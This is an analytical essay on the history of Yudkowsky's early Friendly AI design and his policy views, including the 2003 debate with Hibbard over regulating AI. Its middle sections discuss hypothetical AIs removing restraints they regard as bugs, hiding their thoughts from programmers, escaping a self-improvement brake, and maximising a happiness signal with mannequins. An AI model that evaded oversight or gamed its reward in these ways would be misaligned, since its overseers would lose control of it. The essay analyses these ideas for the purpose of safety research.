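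Yudkowsky warns readers not to rely on his dates, because he could not stand to read his old writing, people who had been there had already corrected him once, and he wasn't sure what order the events came in. A commenter under his *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) refers to his "late 2002" realization, which fits a six-year gap from 1996. The idea was certainly in place by May 2004, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a Friendly AI would more accurately be called a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process".

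If the memoir is right about the sequence, Yudkowsky came to the goal problem because his view of morality changed. His view of technology had already changed in 1997 or 1998, when he recognised that nanotechnology could end human life, and this made him pursue AI faster without considering its goals. He began to work on goals two years later, because he had started to doubt that every sufficiently intelligent mind would do what is right. He still thought this belief was probably true, so he didn't have to lose his faith in superintelligence before he could ask the question. His distrust of regulators did not change.

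This counts heavily against the strongest version of the causal claim. Whether a person has a goal problem to solve depends on whether he believes that any superintelligence will be good, not on how he feels about technology. The memoir doesn't rule out that optimism affected how soon Yudkowsky gave up that belief and what he did next.

### What he kept

Looking back, Yudkowsky thinks he should have stopped everything in 2001 and rethought his plans from the beginning, because he had discarded the assumption that AI could not be dangerous. Instead he repeated his old arguments that governments can't ban or control new technologies. He did so in a message to the Extropians that February, which called Joy's remedies unworkable. He gave up one plan, an open-source Manhattan Project that would have tried every approach to AI at once, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute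 had enough money, and he still regarded scientific secrecy as wicked.

By 2008 he considered his earlier hopes for science and private industry "equally wrongheaded", and he had more sympathy for what technophobes said about the damage done by enthusiasts. But he still thought that enthusiasts were more or less correct about the awful consequences of regulation, and that he had been right when younger about how hard it would be for a government to do anything sensible about Friendly AI. He no longer expected the market to do any better, so this was a very limited kind of libertarianism.

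His example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines. The economist Robin Hanson had raised its slowness, and a commenter had responded by citing thalidomide, a drug that caused about 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 in the US, where only a small amount was given away. Yudkowsky replied with an estimate that the FDA's longer approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good drugs. On those figures, the delay does four to twenty-four times as much harm as good. He added that nobody could count the drugs that companies never developed because approval costs too much, which would make the FDA look worse.

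In the comments under his post, one reader pointed out that the estimate leaves out quack medicines that nobody tries to sell because they would never pass review. It measures the harm of a longer review but little of the benefit of having one. Another reader thought it a "huge mistake" to generalize from medicine to technology, because an unsafe steam engine in the nineteenth century could kill a few dozen people and modern technologies can do much more harm. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same objection to Max More in 2005, when he wrote that rules suited to medicines fail when the risk is extinction. So he could defend the FDA estimate in 2008 without contradicting himself, but the estimate is not an argument against regulating AI, and he did not offer it as one.

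### Whether the optimism shaped the remedy

Yudkowsky's admission that optimism delayed him is fairly believable because it is embarrassing and fits the dates of his early essays, although he had an incentive to confess in a series of posts about his past folly. The memoir is much weaker evidence about what shaped his choice of remedy, because he could list only the mistakes he had recognized by the time he wrote it. In 2008 he still distrusted regulators. If that distrust had steered him away from laws and treaties in 2001, he would have remembered it as good judgment and not listed it as a bias.

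In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky says his reasons for starting to work on Friendly AI "don't matter at all", since what counts is that he worked and got better with practice. That may be good advice, but it leads him away from those reasons, which matter most to someone asking whether his politics influenced his choices.

His description of 2001 still gives the causal claim some support. He had just learned that the technology he was rushing to build might kill everyone, and he answered the proposal to stop with arguments he had prepared when he thought AI was perfectly safe. Those arguments may have been correct, but he didn't re-examine them, and he had grown up thinking of regulators as villains and moderates as people looking for applause. It's hard to believe this had no effect on which remedies he took seriously. It would have led him to rule out a ban, but not to take up goal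 design, which he was already working on.

Regulation was also a factor in his choice of which technology to pursue. The commenter who mentioned late 2002 also found a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December that year, saying he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence. He would gladly hand over his ideas if somebody provided at least a hundred million dollars a year and found a way round "all the legal problems with the FDA". He thought nobody would, and computers kept getting faster, so he favoured an institute for artificial intelligence instead. He was describing a practical obstacle more than objecting to regulation on principle, and he put the lack of money first. But if the legal problems were as serious as he thought, the FDA helped push him towards the more dangerous project.

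By the end of 2004, Yudkowsky was describing a race against a new opponent. He now wrote that survival required someone to build a Friendly AI before somebody else "hacks together" a self-improving one, which he thought was the easier job. On SL4, Justin Corwin worried that governments might not leave such a technology in private hands, and that rivals might steal or copy it. Yudkowsky answered that he did not intend to build anything user-friendly enough to steal. Someone who stole the manuscript of *The Lord of the Rings* could not flip a switch and give it a different hero, he said, and a thief would find it just as hard to turn a Friendly AI to another purpose, though he might still blow up the world. This answer concerns the AI's design and leaves out much of Corwin's question about power. It might work against thieves, but it does not address builders who choose a selfish purpose from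 the start, or whether governments should have a say.

Yudkowsky may have disregarded such builders for a reason other than politics. When the researcher Carl Shulman asked under *Raised in Technophilia* what he had thought about engineered plagues, nuclear weapons and robotic weapons, Yudkowsky said that he had noticed plagues after nanotechnology, and that the other two had not seemed likely to cause total extinction. Someone who sorts dangers by whether they would kill everybody will also overlook a dictator with an obedient machine, because a dictator usually wants people to rule. Yudkowsky does not say that he reasoned this way about dictators, but it would explain why he overlooked them without any reference to regulators.

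Yudkowsky also stopped hurrying. In 2008 the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, told him that a team that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose to one that didn't. Yudkowsky replied that a researcher has to blank out his rivals and "the ticking clock" before he can see what the problem demands. He was no longer trying to win a race, but he still wanted to work on the machine's goals.

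## How Creating Friendly AI located the danger and ranked the policies

When Yudkowsky announced the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, he listed the size of each part. The policy chapter took up 34 of about 740 kilobytes, less than five per cent, and most of the rest is about how to build the machine. In the contents list, he had already marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign. He gave a plus to selective support, his policy of speeding up the technology one prefers instead of restricting the others. He had therefore reached his verdicts before he asked for comments on the draft, and he kept them in version 1.0 that June.

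The policy chapter comes last, but that is weak evidence that Yudkowsky worked out the design first and drew the policy from it. Authors can write chapters in any order, and he had already told the Extropians in February that Joy's remedies would not work. A better test is whether his case for the design needs any premise about governments, and whether his case against governments needs the design.

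### A goal that the machine keeps

Yudkowsky started from an engineer's idea of caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is cautious if he assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer designing the bridge is cautious if she assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it would have its own nanotechnology, and that nobody could shut it down. He also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, so for him this was a forecast as well as a safety margin. On these assumptions, a method that works only while the AI is stupid, misinformed or confined is useless, so designers have to work on the AI's goals.

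In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only final goal, and the AI pursues everything else because it predicts that doing so will lead to Friendliness. It improves itself, for example, because a more capable AI could do people more good. If a step stops leading to the main goal, the AI has no reason to take it, so the main goal never has to override a lesser one. Yudkowsky applied this to the machine that dismantles the solar system to settle the Riemann Hypothesis. A Friendly AI would want the proof only because somebody had asked for it, and killing that person would defeat the purpose. The disaster could still happen if the AI failed to look far enough ahead, or if a programmer had made the proof its main goal.

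He expected programmers to make mistakes about the main goal as well, so he proposed that the AI treat their statements about its goals as evidence of the right goals, much as it treats their statements about facts. He illustrated this with a factual example. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000, and a programmer says so in 9,000 of those. In the other 90,000, a programmer says so by mistake in only 9. An AI that hears the statement must be in one of these 9,009 worlds, and the statement is true in 9,000 of them, so its confidence rises from 10 to 99.9 per cent.

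The jump is so large because the AI expects false assurances to be very rare. If it expected 9,000 of them instead of 9, the same statement would raise its confidence only to 50 per cent. A young AI would therefore follow its programmers almost completely, and a mature one could correct them. Program code has no special authority either. According to Yudkowsky, a craving for ice cream written into the AI's source code would last only if telling the AI that it ought to crave it would work just as well.

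Yudkowsky distinguished three problems: what Friendliness consists of, how an AI can learn it, and how to build an AI that wants to learn it. He thought only the last was unique to the field. He called lists of forbidden actions "worse than useless" without a theory of the other two.

### Restraints and the adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky thought films had trained people to worry about the wrong things. People imagine AIs as slaves who may revolt or allies who may betray them, and they pile on safeguards. He called this the adversarial attitude. He argued that humans resent their masters because their ancestors lived in tribes where a man who overthrew the chief got more food and better mates. In his view, resentment is a complicated product of evolution and would not appear in source code by accident.

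He also objected on engineering grounds. An AI that can rewrite itself will eventually read its own code. If it finds a restraint that its main goal gives it no reason to keep, it will regard the restraint as a bug. The programmers then need an inhibition to protect the restraint, another to protect that inhibition, and they have to interrupt the AI whenever it starts a new line of thought. Every gain in its intelligence becomes a threat to them. He called this the Adversarial Swamp, and summed up his alternative in the sentence "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

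This allows safeguards, but the AI must agree with them so fully that it would rebuild them if somebody deleted them. Yudkowsky thought it could agree because it would judge itself as it judges anything else. A young AI would say that another new and untested AI needs safeguards and, without a human's bias in its own favour, should reach the same verdict about itself. His main example was a rule that the AI must never hide its thoughts from its programmers, backed by a record of those thoughts on storage that it cannot alter. The AI can see that if a future version of itself believes in hiding something, that version is more likely to have gone wrong than to have found a good reason.

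He admitted that an AI that has gone badly wrong will ignore the rule, and that one still Friendly enough to follow it hardly needs it. The rule is useful mainly because a Friendly AI can help its programmers prepare for a later failure.

The argument depends on claims about evolution and about machines that rewrite themselves, not on opinions about governments or about whether technology is good for people. A socialist who distrusted computers could accept it if he accepted those claims.

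### A brake on self-improvement

One part of the design does look like a restraint. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that could improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky compared Lenat's switching it on with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously an alleged three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and did the calculations to rule it out. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had worried about Eurisko. It was safe only because its self-improvement could not take off, and if it had, nothing in its design would have guided what followed.

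He proposed a counter for any system of this kind. It goes up by one each time the system makes a discovery or improves a rule, and it resets when a programmer presses a button to confirm that everything still looks all right. In his example, the system makes 1,000 improvements on a normal day and the limit is 50,000. If the programmers take a two-week holiday, the counter rises by only 14,000. If the system starts making 10,000 improvements an hour, it reaches the limit in five hours unless someone keeps confirming. The system checks the counter at every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

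A simple program could just shut down at the limit. A cleverer one might notice the shutdown and remove it as a fault, so Yudkowsky wanted to build the brake into its goals:

| Improvements since the last confirmation | Value the AI puts on further growth | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50,000 | +1000 | It goes on improving itself |
| 50,000 | −100 | It stops seeking growth and calls the programmers |
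| 51,000 | −10,000 | It goes into stasis until they arrive |
| 51,050 | | Separate emergency code saves it and shuts it down |

The second step exists because some learning happens automatically, so the count may rise even after the AI has stopped trying to grow. Suppose a job worth +500 would also teach the AI something. With a penalty of −100, the job is still worth +400, so the AI does it. With a penalty of −10,000, the total is −9,500, so the AI does nothing.

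The AI can accept these values because they follow from its main goal. It wanted to grow in order to do more good later, and growth without human guidance may lead to an AI that does harm. If a further step is worth +1000 when it goes well and −1,000,000 when it goes wrong, the second figure being invented for this illustration, then a chance of about 0.11 per cent of going wrong brings the step's expected value down to −100, and a chance of about 1.1 per cent brings it to −10,000. The AI only has to doubt itself a little more as the count rises, without disliking growth, and it can keep the improvements it has already made.

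Yudkowsky knew that the counter would miss an AI that made a few very good improvements, or one that reached general intelligence before its first 50,000 improvements. He guessed that it gave 90 per cent of the benefit for 10 per cent of the effort. It provides only a pause, since he doubted that any sound goal system could justify a permanent delay. If rivals are close behind, the pause has to be short, or a project that ignores Friendliness will overtake the one that paused.

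He also feared a global panic, so if a takeoff began in a laboratory, he wanted the staff to call an adviser whom the Institute hoped to employ, who would tell nobody else, not even him. A handful of people would then decide everybody's future in secret, and nobody outside could check whether they were trustworthy.

### Why AI should come first

The policy chapter opens with explicit techno-optimism. Yudkowsky wrote that society never goes back in time and that not all changes are for the good, "though most are". He thought that people who try to stop a technology first flinch from the idea of it and then persuade themselves that it can be stopped.

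The remark about change has little effect on the rest of the argument, because he goes on to compare dangers. He imagines a choice between a definite 20 per cent existential risk and a plan with an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding all existential risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. People who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the plan, although its total risk is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9). Making this calculation does not require optimism.

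He put AI first because it was the only one of the powerful new technologies that could have a conscience. A Friendly AI working on nanotechnology could develop defences and refuse to develop weapons. Success with AI would therefore reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. As he said, this argument can hold even if AI is no safer than nanotechnology, but it depends on programmers having a good chance of building the conscience. If the chance is poor, putting AI first only makes the disaster happen sooner.

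Yudkowsky's other argument for haste was about computing power, which he expected to keep doubling every couple of years or faster. More computing power makes it easier to build an AI by brute force, but he thought it did nothing to make Friendliness easier. As computing power grew, the intelligence needed to create AI would slowly fall, first to the level of the best research group of the day, then to that of any good hacker, until somebody could create an AI by accident. The research group would probably be clever enough to handle Friendliness too, but the hacker probably would not. He therefore thought the best time to build a Friendly AI was soon after AI became possible. This argument is pessimistic, and even someone who regretted the invention of the computer could accept it.

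### Two minus signs and a plus

Yudkowsky thought that safety already had an advantage without regulation, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to solve the problem. A regulatory committee would instead enforce whatever sounded plausible to its members. He expected them to choose something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, and to insist that the laws be unbreakable. The committee would then see an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole and close it. He thought a review board of distinguished elderly scientists would be no better than Congress.

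He thought a board would help in one case, where a leading project understood the problem even less well than the board did. But he feared the chaos the board would cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He also thought official backing for any theory, including his own, would replace argument with political influence and stop the theory from improving.

Yudkowsky then argued that nobody could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could verify. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint so that copying errors scramble it. An inspector can check that fairly easily and, with more trouble, could check whether an AI has some of the features Yudkowsky recommended. But the inspector could not tell whether the programmers had fooled themselves about why a rule was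 good before they taught it to the AI. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

The demand for a guarantee makes this easier to prove than it should be. Governments have building codes even though no code guarantees that a house will stand. A better example is Yudkowsky's own counter, which he called a mundane programming problem and wanted in every self-improving system. An inspector could check whether a laboratory had installed one, and a law requiring it would at least cover projects that had never heard of him. The counter wouldn't make an AI Friendly, but he thought it a good idea even for a project that does nothing else. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called Yudkowsky's neglect of the political process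 "a fundamental error".

Joy had written that "we" must relinquish the dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky objected that there is no such "we", and that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. He thought AI could at most be banned in the United States and most other countries. Computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had not joined the ban, then of smaller factions, and finally of one person in a basement. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case before anyone tried to stop computers from improving.

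He allowed that bans can work on other technologies. Public hostility might keep human cloning rare, expensive and secret, and its opponents could count that as a success. With AI the aim is to prevent even a single case, so a ban that stops ninety-nine projects out of a hundred has failed. He thought a ban would also do harm, because the project it missed would probably belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about Friendliness, and because it would stop his ideas from spreading among academics. He added that advocates of relinquishment want to feel in control and cannot bear to plan for failure. Even if this is true, it has no bearing on whether a ban would work.

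Selective support, the policy Yudkowsky marked with a plus, resembles what Bostrom called differential technological development. The Institute was already practising it by planning its own AI, urging other projects to adopt Friendly AI and spreading the theory. Yudkowsky pointed out that every extra supporter helps a little, whereas a law does nothing until its backers have enough votes to pass it. He also accepted informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing, with design features and test problems to help them. But the policy offers no way to stop a project that ignores the persuasion.

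### Which of the reasons depend on his politics

A reader who dislikes new technology and trusts her government, but who believes in the hard takeoff and accepts what Yudkowsky says about minds, would reject his remark that most changes are for the good. She would also reject his brief ethical objection to regulation, that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process. His case doesn't depend on either. She could still accept that a ban with one gap in it fails, that waiting makes careless projects more dangerous, and that no inspector can see whether a programmer has deceived himself.

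She would hesitate to accept his forecasts about people. He predicts that committees will choose bad theories, that Congress will pass unworkable rules, that the smartest researchers will also be the most careful, and that nations will not cooperate. Some of these factual claims may be true, but he supports them with little more than a few comparisons. Someone who grew up seeing regulators as villains would find them easier to believe than she would. He also compares the best researchers with a poor committee, and More had accused supporters of precaution of weighing the two sides just as unevenly.

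Yudkowsky's trust in clever researchers is the weakest of these forecasts, because his own argument about computing power undermines it. He expected more computing power to make AI easier to build, until ordinary programmers could do it. He could then no longer rely on clever researchers in place of regulation, and he said that safety might depend on how widely people had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

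The influence could also have run from the design to the politics. Suppose someone with no opinion about regulation comes to believe that safety depends on whether the AI shares its makers' will and whether they were honest with themselves. She will conclude that officials cannot see what matters, and the rules they could enforce, about locked rooms and unbreakable commands, will seem useless or even harmful to her. If she instead thought the danger lay in the number of laboratories or in who owned the largest computers, law would look far more promising, since officials can count laboratories and computers. A distrust of regulation can therefore follow from the goal-specification framing, and we cannot tell which came first from finding both in one book.

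Yudkowsky's own distrust was older than the design, so the design cannot have created it. But the design did give him a new argument for that distrust. The two beliefs then supported each other, which probably made both harder to give up.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI must want to be good, because it could outthink its makers and rewrite any rules they imposed. He also thought that formal rules would fail on laboratories, which needed informal persuasion. Both views sound libertarian, so a reader might suspect that politics shaped the design. But a laboratory cannot rewrite the law, so his argument about AI doesn't carry over to laboratories, and he did not claim that it did.

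### Why only humans abuse power

The book discusses power at length, mostly as a fact about human psychology. Yudkowsky thought evolution had given people a tendency to abuse power and to overestimate their own altruism while gathering it. He distinguished power that a person can use for any purpose, such as Rockefeller's, from power that is useful only for a cause, such as Gandhi's. He thought even idealists drift towards the first kind while believing they still serve the cause, so people have good reason to fear anyone who acquires too much power.

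Yudkowsky thought power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and an AI would not share that history. Near the end of the design chapters of *Creating Friendly AI*, he concluded that there was no good reason for the first Friendly superintelligence not to race to the greatest material power it could get. This conclusion depended strictly on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power, and he wanted the AI to be able to examine that claim for itself. He argued that an AI might have absolute physical power without using it to dominate people.

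He then asked what the AI should do with its power, starting from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which humanity lives in many independent communities of computer minds. Yudkowsky did not believe this could last. If attack is stronger than defence, one aggressor will destroy the rest. If defence is stronger, nobody can rescue the victims of a community whose rulers create and torture trillions of people. If new communities keep forming, sooner or later one of them will be evil.

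Yudkowsky's solution was the Sysop, a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Harming someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. People could otherwise do as they liked, and the Sysop would step in only to prevent such harm, for example if someone tried to turn his own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Everyone alive would be offered one six-billionth of the solar system. Yudkowsky thought real altruism would probably lead to this arrangement, but he left the decision to the AI, which would prefer several independent civilisations if it found that one underlying system was dangerous.

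Yudkowsky's extropian background shows more clearly here than in his account of the danger. The Sysop enforces consent and property and otherwise leaves people alone, which is close to a libertarian's ideal state. But it also breaks with extropian doctrine, because Max More rejected central control and Yudkowsky proposed a single mind underneath everything. In the book's answers to common questions, Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection that human economies rely on selfish individuals because humans are selfish, and that minds in general need not work that way. He distrusted human rulers far more than central rule, and he followed his theory of minds where it conflicted with extropian doctrine.

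The argument about corruption shows at most that a well-made AI will stay good. It doesn't cover a badly made one, such as Bostrom's paperclip machine, which takes over the Earth without being corrupt. The argument also leaves out the people who build the AI, who on Yudkowsky's own premise are the kind of creature that abuses power.

In Yudkowsky's design, no builder could rule through the AI. A mature Friendly AI would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's, and would base its own on what humans have in common. If 5 per cent of people each thought it fair that they should get the whole solar system, their wishes would point in different directions and add up to very little, while the wish for equal shares would add up to a great deal. He compared the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser.

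But that protects humanity only from builders who adopt the design. A builder who wants to rule will leave this part out. Yudkowsky could have replied that a superintelligence would strip out any obedience imposed on it, and the would-be dictator would die with everyone else, but this works only as an answer to a crude restraint. If the builder makes serving him the AI's main goal and builds everything else on that, as a Friendly AI builds everything on Friendliness, then by Yudkowsky's own reasoning the AI would keep that goal. In another passage he uses "Worship the great leader, John Doe" as an example of a philosophy that passes from one mind to another without changing.

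So Yudkowsky did think about the misuse of power, but he treated it as something that good design would remove, and it dropped off the list of dangers. One worry he addressed was that the Singularity would benefit only the rich. He replied that a Friendly superintelligence wouldn't care how much money anyone had, and that the worry made sense only if the change were slow and came without Friendly AI. With a hard takeoff, there would be no long period in which companies owned powerful machines and the rest of the world did not.

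His remarks on commercial AI suggest what such a period might be like. He looked forward to the first AI that refused to aim cigarette advertisements at people and told its owners to buy a simpler tool. He also accepted that a company wouldn't want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive about layoffs, and he recommended a lighter version of Friendliness for commercial projects, which would let owners keep their tools obedient. He judged that no commercial system of the time was likely to threaten humanity. But a slow change would give firms many years to use better systems against other people.

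### Ten projects but not a hundred

Competition between developers is the one danger outside the AI itself that Yudkowsky discussed at some length. He began by predicting that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on building an AI as on making it Friendly. He thought rivals who skipped the Friendliness work would gain some time, but that differences in talent and money would probably matter more. The ratio was only a prediction from his own theory, which had never produced an AI.

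The reassurance fails once computing power is abundant. Developers could then breed AIs by directed evolution, testing many variants and keeping the best. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would be harder to achieve that way and would take most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive this with "ten competing first-rank AI projects—but not a hundred".

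He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why the number of projects matters so much. Suppose each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of taking Friendliness seriously, and one that doesn't is enough to cause disaster. The chance that all of them take it seriously is about 60 per cent with ten projects (0.95 to the tenth power) and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Disaster becomes less likely if every project is more careful or if there are fewer projects.

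Yudkowsky adopted only the first remedy. He wanted the theory of Friendliness to spread through the whole field and a Friendly AI to arrive before computing power became abundant. In the policy chapter he considered regulating AI design and banning AI altogether, but he never considered a law that would keep the number of projects near ten, although such a law would not require an inspector to understand anyone's goals. He would probably have answered that abundant computers let anyone enter the race, and that nobody could stop computers from improving. This answer and his case against relinquishment both depend on the forecast that computers will keep improving regardless, which is a claim about what governments can do rather than about the nature of minds.

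## The 2003 mailing-list dispute over regulating AI

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought governments could do far more about AI than Yudkowsky allowed. On 9 May 2003 he posted a critique of the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* and its Guidelines, a shorter set of recommendations that drew on it. He posted it to two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI, the second named for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. Hibbard had already set out his own theory of safe AI in a book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*. The argument went on for three weeks, and he returned to it in 2005 and 2006. In 2012 the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a new exchange with him, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012).

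### Who would set the values

Hibbard's main criticism was political. He expected the Singularity to overturn existing power relations, and he thought people with power and wealth would see this coming and try to manipulate it. In his view, the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. The corporations and governments that owned the larger computers would therefore decide what the AIs valued, with corporations choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

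Hibbard did not think well-meaning researchers could prevent this. A researcher's breakthrough would be public, or his employer would own it, or he would sell it. The government might also seize it, as Hibbard said it had done with research on codes in the 1970s. He thought only a strong public movement could force the owners to protect everyone's interests, and that this would require a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He compared such rules to those on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He therefore saw governments as both a threat and the remedy, and relied on voters to keep them acting in the public interest.

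He also complained that the Guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. Only a superintelligence could apply the Institute's definition of friendliness, he added, so programmers would have to choose the values that guided the AI's learning until it became superintelligent. His worry was again that a wealthy organisation could use either gap to build an AI for its own purposes and still claim to follow the recommendations.

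Hibbard's last criticism concerned the Institute's reliance on Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind adjusts its degrees of belief as evidence comes in. He thought reasoning had to grow out of sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a reward.

Hibbard wrote later that month that he agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI's safety depends primarily on its values. He wanted a federal agency to supervise AI, yet he accepted much of the goal-specification framing, so people could accept it without opposing regulation. He differed from Yudkowsky in asking who would choose the goals and what would make them choose well.

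### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied that he thought few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger came from people who would do it by accident. He also argued that there was no conflict of interest for politics to settle. In his view, anyone who knew how to give an AI a particular set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented the whole species. A person who understood the problem that deeply would not use the knowledge for something "so small and mean" as personal power. Anyone who did want personal power would lack the understanding, so his AI would not do what he thought he had told it to do, and he would die with everyone else.

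The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is the link between skill and decency. His only evidence for it was his conviction that nobody could learn the art and stay petty. He had argued in 2001 that humans are prone to abuse power, and he did not explain why AI designers would be exempt. His first step also helps a would-be ruler, since a person who can give an AI fair values can also give it unfair ones.

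He was less absolute about regulation than he had been in 2001. He could imagine rules simple enough for a researcher to follow safely without really understanding intelligence, but he could not write them and thought they might be impossible. He said that no guidelines he could write at the time would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them from scratch. He also thought it was hopeless to force someone who opposed the idea of Friendly AI to build one.

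He then listed six assumptions that he believed lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered the next day.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term", since intelligence includes seeing long-term effects |
| Power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same kind of AI | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones |
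| No AI improves itself rapidly, and there is no "first" AI | He asked where this came from, since his book discusses training young AIs and how AIs evolve |
| Anyone can reliably give an AI any morality | He never said that building a safe AI was easy |
| Officials can tell from a design whether it is safe | People already expect officials to regulate the design of nuclear plants |
| Officials can understand the choices on which people's interests conflict | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at others' expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people |

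Hibbard did not hold some of these views, but he did hold the last two, and they are where the two men really disagreed.

### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said the challenge had defeated every advocate of AI regulation so far. He had asked a similar question on the Extropians' list in October 2000. Eugene Leitl wanted to reduce the number of possible starting points for a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky asked him what he would count as a "win" once nanotechnology, AI and copying minds into computers were all illegal. Brian Atkins, as director of the Institute, asked the same list whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed.

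Hibbard accepted the challenge, though he said he had no practical experience of regulation and professionals would have to refine his ideas. His draft, dated 29 May, covered any machine that learns and can perform at least 10^15 mathematical operations a second. Such a machine would need to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the machine's reward. Harmless learning systems above the limit could be exempted on application, and courts would settle disputes.

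Most of the message was about enforcement. Under the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs and a review by the national academies of science and engineering. Chips are widespread but made in few factories, so manufacturers could build a lock into every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit. The lock would stop the chip from working in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, since ambitious projects need many people and people quarrel. Treaties would ban military use and set up international inspections like those for nuclear material. Under the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams and proved to them that the design complied.

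Hibbard listed ways his plan could fail. Someone might reach human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations a second, a ten-thousandth of his limit, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan. He thought officials would have to adapt as they went, but would need to enforce the rule only until the Singularity, when safe AIs would take over.

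Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later, and Hibbard quoted much of the reply the next day. Yudkowsky said that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He said the AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, "which I'm not", he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

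Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. Hibbard already cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, whereas the rule gave the machine only a signal to maximise. More intelligence would help the machine find easier ways of producing that signal. By 2006 Hibbard said he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition of emotions, the core of his draft, but he still insisted that a superintelligence would not mistake tiny smiley faces for happy people. Yudkowsky returned to the smiley-face example in *Magical Categories*.

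But the draft also limited computing power, and the objections that Hibbard quoted do not address that limit. Yudkowsky had repeated on 10 May that enough computing power might let people build an AI without understanding it. If so, a rule that kept most people from using very large computers should reduce the danger, whatever reward the permitted machines used. He could have repeated his 2001 argument that other countries would not join and that computers would keep improving. That would show that the rule could only delay the danger, but a delay could still improve the odds.

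### Whether speed explains the disagreement

Ben Goertzel had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, but he also understood why Hibbard worried. On 23 May he suggested that the Institute expected a hard takeoff, which would follow from a radical insight in design, while Hibbard expected a soft takeoff, in which AI arrives gradually and government regulation and peer review have time to work. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

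The messages support this diagnosis well, as Yudkowsky and Hibbard each came close to admitting that his advice depended on his own timetable. Yudkowsky had said that programs that could not improve themselves rapidly were not the kind of AI he worried about, even if powerful organisations owned them and they had major social effects. If officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". Hibbard replied to Goertzel that he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He thought good judgment came only from long experience, in machines as in people. He also granted that if the Singularity came too quickly for the public to act, nobody need worry about regulation, because it would be too late to regulate.

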